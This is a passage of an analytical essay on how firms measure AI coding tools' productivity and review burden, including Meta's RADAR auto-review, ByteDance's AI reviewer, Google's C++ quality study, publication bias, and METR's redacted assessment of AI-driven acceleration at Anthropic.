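The best numbers on how gains shrink come from outside the firms. Demirer and colleagues compared GitHub developers who had adopted an AI tool with similar developers who had been equally active a year earlier. These are the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

| Weekly output | Code completion | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
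| Lines changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% |
| Repositories worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Agents that work alone and return finished pull requests add to these gains. Developers with all three kinds of tool produce an estimated 17.3 times as many lines of code and 1.3 times as many releases.

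Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing. If the human effort stays the same, the gain at the next stage is:

gain = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

A is the factor by which the earlier stage's output has risen, and θ measures how strongly the next stage depends on that output. As in Kwa's model, σ is the elasticity of substitution, here between the earlier stage's output and human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3. With θ set at 0.5 for illustration, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and no amount of code can raise it much further. In practice, developers would move some of their spare time from writing to reviewing, so the next stage's output would rise by more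 than this.

The table probably exaggerates how much of the extra work goes to waste, because a release with six new features counts the same as a release with two. A team that releases on a fixed schedule, as some Microsoft teams do, can't release more often however much code its engineers write.

The 20% rise in releases is uncertain. Users of Claude Code published 29% more releases, but the estimates for the other two agents were close to zero. People may also adopt new tools just as they start a busy project, which could explain some of the rise. Developers who adopted Docker, a software packaging tool that doesn't use AI, were still making 23% more commits months later, though Docker may have made some of them more productive.

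Demirer and colleagues examined four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, to see whether people used the extra software. The number of new apps rose in most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps didn't attract even a modest number of users. The apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. The data don't cover software that companies build for internal use, and they measure quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads.

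### Meta's growing review queue

Meta has reported the same strain internally. According to Adams and colleagues, lines per human-merged diff rose by 105.9% in a year. Diffs per developer per month rose by 51%, and Meta attributes more than 80% of that growth to agents. If both increases apply to the same work, each developer now merges about three times as many lines for colleagues to read.

The share of diffs that get a review within 24 hours has fallen, though Adams and colleagues don't say by how much. Some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which the median review at Meta finished in 2.5 hours and about 75% finished within a day.

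Meta's response was RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), its system for accepting low-risk diffs without waiting for a human reviewer. It works through these steps:

1. RADAR checks whether the diff is eligible. It excludes open-source code, code subject to financial-reporting controls and files on a blocklist. Human authors need a suitable role and a team that is on call for failures. Each task that Meta's agent RACER performs needs a 60-day record with no production incidents and few reverts, and has a daily limit on diffs.
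2. A machine-learning model scores the diff by how likely it is to cause a production incident. By default, only the safest 5% of human-written diffs qualify. The limit is 20% for most agents and 50% for RACER tasks with a good record.
3. A language model reads the code. It looks for safe kinds of change, such as deleting unused code or adding tests, and for risks, such as logic errors or security holes. It must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that everything is safe, and a single sign of risk sends the diff to a person.
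4. The diff must also pass Meta's automated tests and other checks.
5. An agent's diff merges after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. Human authors can merge at once and have a colleague review the code afterwards. If the diff passes stricter checks, nobody has to review it at all.

Meta exempts edits that follow a fixed rule, such as renaming a function everywhere, from the risk score and the AI review because it has already approved the rule. One part of the company effectively switches off the risk score for agents' diffs and relies on the AI review.

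RADAR has reviewed 535,290 diffs and merged 331,720, or 62% of them. It has handled as many as 25,000 in a day. Compared with other diffs, the revert rate was one third as high and the production incident rate was one fiftieth as high.

Median review time was also 35% lower for diffs that went through RADAR than for those with a human reviewer. Adams and colleagues say that the median time from publishing a diff to closing it was "over 330%" lower, but a time can't fall by more than 100%. They may mean that diffs with human reviewers took several times as long.

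### Why the ratios don't show that RADAR is safe

RADAR selects diffs that were already unlikely to cause trouble. In Adams and colleagues' example of how the risk score can work, the riskiest 10% of diffs contain 60% of those that cause incidents, and the other 90% contain 40%. A diff in the risky group is therefore 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as one outside it, a gap that comes entirely from sorting diffs by risk. RADAR's limits are usually much stricter than in this example, and the AI review then removes any diff that looks risky.

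Selection could even hide harm. Suppose low-risk diffs cause one incident per 100,000 when people review them, and all other diffs cause 100. Now suppose that RADAR takes over the low-risk diffs and misses faults that human reviewers would have caught:

| Who reviews the low-risk diffs | Incidents per 100,000 low-risk diffs | Incidents per 100,000 other diffs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 100 | 1/100 |
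| RADAR | 2 | 100 | 1/50 |

In this invented case, RADAR has doubled the number of incidents from low-risk diffs, yet Meta would still report the ratio it actually reported. Similarly, if low-risk diffs already had a third of the usual revert rate, a reviewer that did nothing would produce the published revert result.

RADAR's reported revert rate may also be misleadingly low, because Adams and colleagues divide reverts by all the diffs RADAR reviewed, including about 200,000 that it didn't merge. If all the reverts came from the 331,720 diffs it did merge, the revert rate for those diffs would be about 1.6 times the reported rate.

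Experts examined every incident linked to a RADAR diff at Meta and concluded that human reviewers wouldn't have caught any of them. This is Meta's one piece of evidence that selection can't explain. It is reassuring, but it's hard to judge after the fact what reviewers would have caught, and the experts didn't examine reverts this way.

Adams and colleagues also argue that safety did not fall when Meta let the safest 50% of diffs qualify for RADAR instead of the safest 25%. But they report only the overall ratios, not the rates before and after the change, so these figures can't show whether they are right.

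A fair test would also send a random sample of RADAR-approved diffs to human reviewers. Incidents are probably too rare for the trial to detect a difference, but it could compare reverts and count the faults reviewers found. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not use random assignment.

### AI fixes for reviewers' comments

Meta did run randomised trials of another review tool, MetaMateCR. When a reviewer leaves a comment such as "check that this key exists first", the tool drafts a fix in code, which the code's author can accept with a click.

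Maddila and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with two versions of Meta's Llama model that they had trained on internal code. They fine-tuned the first version on about 2,900 pairs of comments and fixes that experts had checked. They wanted far more data for the second, but seven annotators needed 14 weeks to bring the total to 18,000 pairs. So the team trained a small model to pick out good pairs, and it added 46,000 in less than a day.

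On a test of 206 comments, GPT-4o exactly reproduced the engineer's fix for 122 (59%), the first Llama version for 130 (63%) and the second for 140 (68%). These differences are modest. GPT-4o's fixes often worked but could be out of date. In one example, it used an old PHP function where Meta's engineers would use a faster one from Hack.

In the first trial, in October and November 2024, some diffs came with GPT-4o's fixes and others had no AI fixes. The fixes made reviews slower. Reviewers felt responsible for checking the AI's code as well as their colleague's, even though the author was supposed to decide whether to use it. Meta withdrew the tool and changed the display so that reviewers saw a fix only if they chose to open it. It then ran a second trial:

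| Change when AI fixes were available | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Time the diff spent in review | 5.5% longer | 0.4% longer |
| Time reviewers spent looking at it | 6.7% longer | 1.2% longer |
| Total time until the diff closed | 3.0% longer | 0.3% longer |

The first two slowdowns in the first trial were statistically significant, but no difference in the second trial was. Hiding the fixes probably solved most of the problem. However, the p-value of .66 for reviewers' viewing time implies a 95% interval from roughly 4% less time to 7% more, so the second trial can't rule out a slowdown as large as the first.

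The second trial also showed no overall time savings. Engineers applied an AI fix for 10.5% of the comments that called for a code change, but diffs closed no sooner. Each accepted fix may have saved only a few minutes of typing in a process that takes hours.

Meta then gave the Llama versions to all the engineers covered by the tool. The share of these comments that led to an applied fix rose to 16.1% with the first version and 19.7% with the second. Meta didn't randomise these releases, so other changes over the winter may have contributed. The increase between the two versions came mostly from showing more fixes. Code authors accepted 27.6% of the fixes they saw from the first version and 28.7% from the second, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

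### ByteDance's AI reviewer

MetaMateCR needs a person to find the problem first. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, built a tool that looks for problems itself and has more than 12,000 weekly users. *BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how one fine-tuned model checks each change against 219 rules and writes comments. A second model then filters the comments, which is necessary because the first sometimes reports faults that don't exist. In one case, it recommended removing an underscore from a variable name that didn't contain one.

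Precision is the share of the tool's comments that are correct, and recall is the share of real problems that it finds. On a test of 1,397 pieces of code, the second model raised precision from 57% to 66% and lowered recall from 46% to 40%. The team accepted the lower recall because developers stop reading comments from a tool that is often wrong. In daily use, precision peaked at 75%.

The 40% recall figure covers only problems the team already knew about. Sun and colleagues explain that it is hard to count what the tool misses in real work, because many defects appear only after long use.

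Another measure is how often developers change a line after the tool flags it. For code in the language Go, the rate rose from about 15% to 26.7% over 18 weeks, compared with 35–46% for comments by human reviewers. Developers may have changed some of those lines for other reasons. Part of the increase came from removing rules that developers tended to ignore, which raises the average without improving the remaining comments.

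This measure can favour trivial advice. Developers changed the code after 32% of comments about spelling but only 18% of comments about resource leaks, in which a program fails to release memory or connections it no longer needs. Leaks are harder to fix and usually matter more. If ByteDance relied on this measure alone, it might end up with a tool that is better at catching spelling mistakes than serious faults.

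### The company that set out to double its output

He et al. studied code review at a mid-sized software company during a company-wide push to merge more code. In June 2025, the chief technology officer asked engineers to double their merged pull requests within twelve months, with no limit on spending for AI tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

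Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Merged pull requests rose by a similar amount. A difference-in-differences comparison puts the gain from AI at about 1.5 times. The rest of the rise happened for everyone at once, so the researchers can't tell whether AI caused it.

Engineers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

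The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, partly because more people were writing code, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to deal with. The company relied increasingly on AI to review them:

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
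| Human approval without comments | About 50% | About 50% |
| An AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer wrote about as many reviews with comments each month as before, while the number of approvals without comments roughly doubled. An approval without comments may follow a careful reading of good code, but it seems unlikely that nearly all the extra code was good enough to need no comment.

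The company's overall delays eventually fell as fewer pull requests went through human review with comments. Among those that did, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before the surge.

Even so, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but customers are affected by the total number of failures. With three times as many pull requests, even a slightly lower share means many more reverts. The result for individual developers is less useful because it counts the reverts a developer submits rather than how often someone reverts that developer's code.

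Bug fixes also grew faster than other work. At the level of AI use in April 2026, the researchers estimate that each developer opened 2.6 times as many pull requests for bug fixes and 2.1 times as many for new features. Developers may have been clearing old bugs or repairing new code written with AI. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, they were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. This is evidence against a surge in immediate repairs, but the comparison excludes fixes by colleagues and fixes for bugs found after two weeks.

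### Costs that reverts don't show

Google has looked for less obvious drawbacks. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) tracked 3.52 million code changes from April 2025 to April 2026 and examined those in C++, a language that programmers often choose for speed. Google had recorded which characters came from AI as engineers worked, so the researchers didn't have to guess which code was AI-written. The AI-written share of code in major languages rose from 29% to 69% over the year, not far below Pichai's 75%.

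Changes written mostly by AI differed from human-written ones as follows:

| Measure | AI-written compared with human-written |
|---|---|
| Reverts | 0.9 times |
| Failed builds | 1.3 times |
| Review comments | 1.4 times |
| Comments the author must resolve before merging | 1.9 times |
| Time to merge | 1.2 times |

Judged by revert rates alone, AI-written code was slightly better, but it needed more work before it was merged into the shared codebase. The size of the changes probably explains much of the difference in review. The median AI-written change had 89 lines, compared with 33 for the median human-written one, and the researchers didn't adjust the review figures in the table for size. AI-written code may well have received fewer comments per line.

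After release, computing power use grew about 5% more over the year in functions written mostly with AI than in human-written functions, and memory use grew about 8% more. A plausible explanation is that the AI-written code had about twice as many loops, used the standard library less and drew 39% more warnings about needless copying. A program that copies a million invoices when it could pass along the originals still gives the right answer, so nobody has a reason to revert it. But AI-written functions may also belong to newer features that more people are starting to use, which would raise their resource use anyway.

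Google may be able to reduce some of these inefficiencies. When Tran and colleagues asked a coding agent to rewrite 50 functions, adding feedback about the specific kinds of inefficiency cut the number of warnings by 11%.

The revert rate also depends on how engineers respond to faults. If an agent can repair a bad change in ten minutes, engineers may do that instead of reverting it. The revert rate would then fall even if the code had as many faults as before. Counts of production incidents have a similar weakness, because engineers often fix a fault without anyone declaring an incident. When several changes merge close together, engineers may also blame the wrong one for an incident.

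None of these studies counts defects found months after a merge. If the engineer's invoice fix fails only on 29 February, it could sit in the codebase until 2028 and count as a success in every table above. A firm could follow a random sample of AI-written and human-written changes for a year or two and record each bug traced to them, but changes from early 2026 are still too recent for that.

The studies also don't directly measure maintainability, which is how easily another engineer can understand and change the code later. Tran and colleagues count warnings about individual lines, which can't show whether the overall design makes sense. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. In one experiment cited by He and colleagues, developers had no more trouble extending code that others had written with AI help than code written without it. But in an earlier study by He and colleagues, code in open-source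 projects became more complex after developers adopted Cursor.

Automated review could make maintenance harder even if the code is good, because engineers learn how a system works partly by reviewing their colleagues' code. Adams and colleagues think RADAR's time savings outweigh this lost learning for now, since the diffs it handles differ from those people usually review, but they warn that this may change as it takes on more diffs.

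## The limits of studies a firm makes of itself

When Google, Meta and Microsoft study AI coding tools, they study their own engineers and often their own products. A sceptic could discount all the results on the grounds that a firm gains from favourable ones, chooses what to measure and publish, and doesn't let outsiders check its data.

Studies a firm makes of itself can have several problems, which need different remedies. A conflict of interest gives researchers or their employer a reason to prefer one answer. Selective publication hides disappointing results, even if every published figure is correct. Confidentiality withholds details that readers need to interpret a figure. Even an honest, complete and fully open study can still describe something that is true only at the firm that ran it.

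### What a firm gains from good results

Murphy-Hill and colleagues note that their employer, Microsoft, sells AI tools and owns GitHub. One of the two command-line agents they compared was therefore Microsoft's own, and it came out ahead of the other, Claude Code. The result suits Microsoft, which is a reason to be wary of it, although the researchers themselves raised doubts about the comparison.

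Paradis and colleagues at Google tested three features that the company had built. They write that continued investment in such tools depends partly on evidence that the tools save time or raise output, and they conclude that their results support further investment. A separate team recruited the participants, so the researchers at least did not choose them.

But a firm that gives AI tools to its engineers also pays for them, so it has a reason to want to know whether they really work. Murphy-Hill and colleagues point out that a large organisation can spend millions of dollars a year on tokens. They quote a Fortune report that Meta's employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. At $5 per million tokens, the price Fortune applied to the heaviest user, that would cost $300 million, though Meta may have paid far less.

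A firm's incentive to avoid paying for useless tools does more to keep its private measurements accurate than its published ones, because managers can drop a tool that doesn't work without telling anyone outside the firm.

### Which results reach the public

Firms do publish some unfavorable results. Meta reported that AI-written fixes slowed its reviewers down, *Dear Diary* found no significant change in Microsoft engineers' output, and Google reported no clear speed-up in research at DeepMind. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite other such results, including a two-year study that found no change in the commit counts of 39 developers at one company.

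The three examples from large firms are weaker evidence of openness than they seem, because each came with something the firm might have been glad to publish. Meta had redesigned its tool and removed most of the slowdown. Microsoft's researchers also reported that engineers liked Copilot more after using it. Google's finding appeared in a safety report, where slow progress is reassuring.

Readers cannot tell from a few published disappointing results how many others stayed private. Suppose a firm tries a useless tool in ten departments, and each trial has a standard error of 10 percentage points. The best of the ten will typically show a gain of about 15%. If the firm publishes only that trial, the paper may mislead readers even if it contains no mistakes.

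Researchers can also be selective within a single study. To help interpret their figures, Murphy-Hill and colleagues surveyed people who had attended an internal event about coding agents, and one of them picked representative quotations from the 609 responses. Attendees were probably keener on agents than their colleagues. The selection doesn't affect the estimated 24% gain, which comes from logs, but it could make the explanations for that gain sound more convincing than they are.

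Researchers can look for missing results by comparing small studies with large ones. Small studies are imprecise, so their results should scatter widely on both sides of the true effect. If the disappointing results stay unpublished, the published small studies will show larger average gains than the large ones. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, ran this check on 16 estimates of programmers' productivity from 14 studies published between 2022 and 2025.

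The average effect across all the studies was a Hedges' g of 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.58. Hedges' g is the difference between the average results with and without AI, divided by the standard deviation of individual results. If the standard deviation of task times is 40 minutes, a g of 0.33 means that AI saves about 13 minutes per task on average.

The less precise studies did report larger gains, and by more than chance would explain (p < .001). A second method, trim-and-fill, estimates how many studies would have to be added to make the results symmetrical, and its estimate was zero. Maier and colleagues suggest that the pattern may come from real differences between settings. That is plausible, because laboratory experiments are often small and use short, well-defined tasks that suit AI. Their average g was 0.73, compared with 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source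 projects. But neither method is reliable when effects vary so much between studies, so publication bias remains possible.

Company studies don't show the largest gains, which they should if companies were the main source of exaggeration. But only three of the 14 studies took place in companies, too few to test for publication bias among firms. The p-value for their average (.448) implies an interval from about −0.3 to 0.7, which includes both a moderate slowdown and a large gain.

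Maier and colleagues also rated each study for flaws in its design. Studies with a lower risk of bias had an average effect size (g) of 0.08, against 0.50 for the rest. The gap might be due to chance (p = .089), but it is a reason to worry about weak methods as well as missing papers.

### What outsiders can't check

Confidentiality makes a firm's studies harder for outsiders to check, even when the firm has nothing embarrassing to hide. Paradis and colleagues cite intellectual property as a barrier to outside testing. They offer their task instructions to anyone who asks, but an outsider would also need Google's private code and file storage to carry out the task. Murphy-Hill and colleagues describe their population only as "tens of thousands" of engineers. Adams and colleagues withhold dates, data and the full statistical model in their work on RADAR, Meta's automatic review system.

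Missing details can leave a number without a clear meaning. One example is the impossible cut of "over 330%" that Adams and colleagues report in the median time to close a diff. Suppose the median diff takes ten hours to close with a human reviewer. Here are some things the figure could mean:

| Possible meaning of "330%" | Median with RADAR | Actual reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Human review takes 330% longer | 2.3 hours | 77% |
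| Human review takes 3.3 times as long | 3.0 hours | 70% |
| A misplaced decimal point in 33.0% | 6.7 hours | 33% |

Even a misplaced decimal point is plausible, since Adams and colleagues report a 35% reduction in another measure, review time. Reporting the two medians would have settled the question.

Reporting a ratio without its base rate is a subtler problem. Diffs that RADAR reviewed caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate of other diffs, but Adams and colleagues don't say how often the other diffs cause incidents. If the rate for other diffs is 30 in every 100,000, RADAR's 535,000 diffs would have caused about three incidents. With so few incidents, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 1/18 to 1/260. If the rate is 300 in every 100,000, RADAR's diffs would have caused about 32 incidents, which would make the ratio more reliable but mean ten times as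 many failures for customers. A company deciding whether to copy RADAR would want to know the actual rate.

Researchers who study public repositories can open their data to everyone, but they lack a list of all the engineers who could have used the tool, which Murphy-Hill and colleagues call the "missing denominator". In a hypothetical firm with 1,000 engineers, 400 use a coding agent that raises their output from five merged changes a week to six, but only 100 of them leave a visible signature on their code. An outsider would compare those 100 with the remaining 900 engineers, who include the other 300 users and average 5.33 changes a week. The agent would appear to raise output by 12.5%, when the true figure is 20%.

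The firm could identify all 400 users from its logs and get their grade and years of service from its personnel records. Someone who rejects every study a firm makes of itself therefore has to rely on data with different faults. It makes more sense to trust a firm's count of who used a tool but question its choice of comparison.

### From one firm to another

Even if Microsoft released all its logs, a bank with 300 programmers couldn't use them to determine how coding agents would affect its own output. Microsoft's engineers had used Copilot in their editors for several years before the command-line agents arrived, while the bank's programmers may have had no AI tools. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite other studies that identified AI use from subscriptions or telemetry and found increases in merged pull requests ranging from a few percent to more than 60%, though the tools and methods differed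 as well as the firms.

An average across many studies doesn't tell the bank what to expect either. The confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.58 that Maier and colleagues report applies to the average effect. They also estimate how much the true effect varies from one setting to another, as a variance of 0.22. Adding this to the uncertainty in the average, which has a standard error of 0.13, gives an approximate 95% range for the effect in a single new setting:

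0.33 ± 1.96 × √(0.22 + 0.13²) = −0.6 to 1.3

For the task with a standard deviation of 40 minutes, AI could slow an engineer by 25 minutes or save her about 50. The bank can narrow this range somewhat by looking only at similar workplaces, because differences among laboratories, companies and open-source projects account for about 36% of the variation.

Some findings probably apply to other firms better than percentages do. Reviewers at the bank might well slow down to check AI fixes that appear on their screens, as Meta's reviewers did. The size of the delay would depend on the bank's code and review habits, so the bank would need to run its own trial to measure it.

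### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A firm that won't publish its data can let outsiders examine it and publish their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues for this approach. Some information about its models could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, so the company gives evaluators deep access and has them share their evidence and reasoning.

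METR conducted a study at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR also saw scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released, and forecasts for a future one. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

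METR asked how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much AI contributed to that, a broader question than whether engineers merge more code. Most of the team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, the models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI, and were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

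The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines the results of many benchmarks. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives METR tried fit the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

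Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could attribute the apparent acceleration to a single jump, when the company introduced its Mythos model, and argue that the underlying pace hadn't changed. The scores of later internal models make that explanation harder to believe, but nobody outside Anthropic could have made this comparison without access to those models or their scores.

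Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, though METR could disclose when this had happened. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

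Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted version. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic also removed METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the continuing acceleration. Readers can therefore argue about the rise in benchmark scores but can't check the explanation for it.

Cotra reasons that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers' labour by much more. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more training compute, so they would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power grows no faster than before, labour has to speed up by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the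 estimate to about ten because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said their most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster. This is close to Cotra's estimate, though METR considered the polls very loose evidence. But if AI caused only half of the acceleration, it would have made algorithms improve 1.5 to 2 times as fast, and the same reasoning would give a labour speed-up of only about two to four times. Without the redacted evidence, outsiders can't judge which assumption is better.

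Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, according to Brinsa, Anthropic said publicly that its research had sped up significantly but had not doubled in speed. In its private risk report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below a twofold speed-up but said the true figure might be higher than two. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. "Roughly two" would have been more informative, though the public statement wasn't clearly false.

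The conflict of interest probably encouraged a low figure here. A company wants AI to look powerful when it describes its product to customers, but a fast pace is bad news in a risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

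An outside evaluator can also find that a correct conclusion lacks support. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR accepted the conclusion but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report's evidence.

Outside evaluators also have conflicts of interest. Anthropic says they should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for the assessment but used free tokens from Anthropic. It lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the other companies that have provided access and tokens. METR acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

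The firm also keeps some control over what evaluators examine. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that, in the February review, METR had not considered whether Anthropic was right to leave non-public evidence out of its report. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full assessment, which would let lawmakers read the redacted evidence without Anthropic having to give it to competitors.

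METR has already used the most capable internal models of Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI for a report on catastrophic risk. Google and Meta could also let outsiders examine their productivity data, since checking a claim about merged code should be less sensitive than giving access to those models.

### Cheaper remedies

METR's work at Anthropic took about half a person-year, not counting the time of Anthropic's own staff. That is too much for every study of a new editor feature, but firms could fix particular problems in their studies with much less work.

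Registering a study plan before a rollout would help with selective publication. The firm would state which engineers it will compare, how it will measure output and how it will analyse the results. If pull requests then failed to rise and the paper reported mainly on satisfaction, readers would notice the switch. If the firm registered all its trials, readers could also count the ones that never led to a paper. The plan needn't reveal any private code, but it has to come before the rollout because researchers who already have months of telemetry may have looked at the results before writing it.

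Shared definitions would make it harder for a firm to choose a flattering measure and easier for readers to compare firms. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can verify or refute. Claims about productivity have the same weakness. Google, Meta and Microsoft could agree on how to count a merged change, including how to treat reverts and changes made by automated systems. Their results would still differ because their codebases and tools differ, but readers would know that the counting rule didn't explain the gap. A firm that changed its rule would also have to say so, which would have made Google's rising percentages of AI-written code much easier to interpret.

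Academic co-authors with no stake in the product can reduce a conflict of interest. In the three-company study of Copilot, outside economists worked with Microsoft's researchers and published imprecise results from Accenture along with the more favourable ones from Microsoft. They still depended on the companies for data, and a company can decline to work again with academics who disappoint it. A written right to publish whatever they find would therefore help more than a university affiliation. Academics who join after a trial has ended can't account for trials the firm never showed them.

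The easiest remedy is to publish base rates, which would remove much of the harm from confidentiality. Meta could give the number of production incidents per 100,000 diffs and the two medians behind its "over 330%". If the incident rate is too sensitive to publish, Meta could give a confidence interval around the ratio of 1/50, so that readers could at least see whether it is based on three incidents or 30.
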